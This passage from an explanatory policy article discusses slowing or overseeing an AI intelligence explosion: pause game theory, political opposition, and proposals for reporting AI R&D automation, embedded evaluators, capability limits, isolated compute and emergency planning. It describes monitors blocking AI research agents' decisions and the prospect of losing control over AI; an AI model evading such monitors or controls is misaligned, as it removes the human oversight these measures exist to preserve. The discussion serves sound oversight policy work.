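Another objection is that if American laboratories paused and Chinese ones did not, the pause might only change who led. In the earlier example, suppose that A and B both pause under inspection and each loses x points to a laboratory outside the agreement. The pause still saves each of them 40 points in expected losses, so it remains worthwhile if x is below 40. But a government that thinks military superiority is at stake may put x far higher than a company would, and the Chinese government could reason the same way about its own pause.

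Trump rejects a slowdown. CBS News quoted him in September as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei's call, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if laboratories trained fewer models, so Huang has a financial interest in the question, as the laboratories do. But Trump signed the White House accord and Nvidia joined it, so opposing a slowdown does not necessarily mean opposing all oversight.

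The motives of the companies calling for restraint are also under suspicion. Business Today has reported an accusation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are slowing AI progress to control the market. An agreement among leading companies to hold back new products could protect them from competition even if they made it for safety reasons. Public rules and independent inspectors would reduce this danger, because the companies would not be setting the terms.

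### Measuring, inspecting and preparing

Several measures would help people detect a transition without stopping research. The September paper by Chan and colleagues sets out three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

**Seeing what is happening.** Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard measurements to governments and independent auditors. They draw on an earlier paper led by Chan, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026). The measurements fall into three groups:

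- To judge whether an explosion is likely, companies would report what limits their research and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. These are the missing figures that make the strength of the feedback loop so hard to estimate.
- To detect its start, they would report how much of the research AI produces and how quickly algorithms improve.
- To show whether people are still in control, they would report how they decide to give an AI system a larger role in research, who supervises it, and what has gone wrong.

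Anthropic has published a few such figures and wants other laboratories to do the same. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. About 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers. In one week of July, safety work used around 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research.

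A single figure of this kind is of little use, but a series can be informative. If computing power for research tripled and the safety share fell from 6 to 2 per cent, safety research would have no more computing power than before, while other research would have much more. The comparison works only if companies define safety work in the same way, and Business Today notes that the industry has no standard methods.

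InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed international standards that would include shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. Common definitions would make it harder for a company to move its own threshold when it got close. But OpenAI does not intend the standards as a system of licences or compulsory approval, and each government would decide whether to put them into law. Pachocki goes further, suggesting that the companies' voluntary frameworks could eventually become widely mandated standards.

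Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to work inside some AI companies, or to test systems before the companies use them internally. They point to American nuclear and banking regulators as models. An evaluator who is present when a company decides to give agents more freedom can ask what the alternatives were, instead of relying months later on the records the company kept and chose to share.

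Embedded evaluators could also check compliance with a joint pause, if they could report what they found. In the example of the two laboratories, an inspector who discovers a secret training run does nothing to deter cheating if that finding is redacted before the rival sees it. InfoCom reported in September that the industry had not yet agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

Governments could allow development to continue only if monitoring is adequate, or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Under a limit of 15 index points a year, a company whose models were improving by 28 points a year would reach the limit in about six and a half months. The company might respond by improving its models at tasks the index does not cover, so such a limit needs better measures than those now available.

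Other proposals are to run certain automated research on computers cut off from outside networks and to prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the rest. Governments could also reward safety research and neglected medical uses with prizes, tax relief or computing power. To reduce the risk of conflict, they could share information about incidents and fund ways to verify international agreements. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse some of these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

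**Preparing society.** The third priority is useful even if nobody can slow AI down. Governments could write and rehearse emergency plans for sudden unemployment, international crises or a loss of control over AI. They could also fund medical defences against engineered diseases and learn to use AI safely in their own work. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful uses of the technology, including by governments. Such safeguards can take years to build, so starting work on them only after an explosion had begun would be too late.
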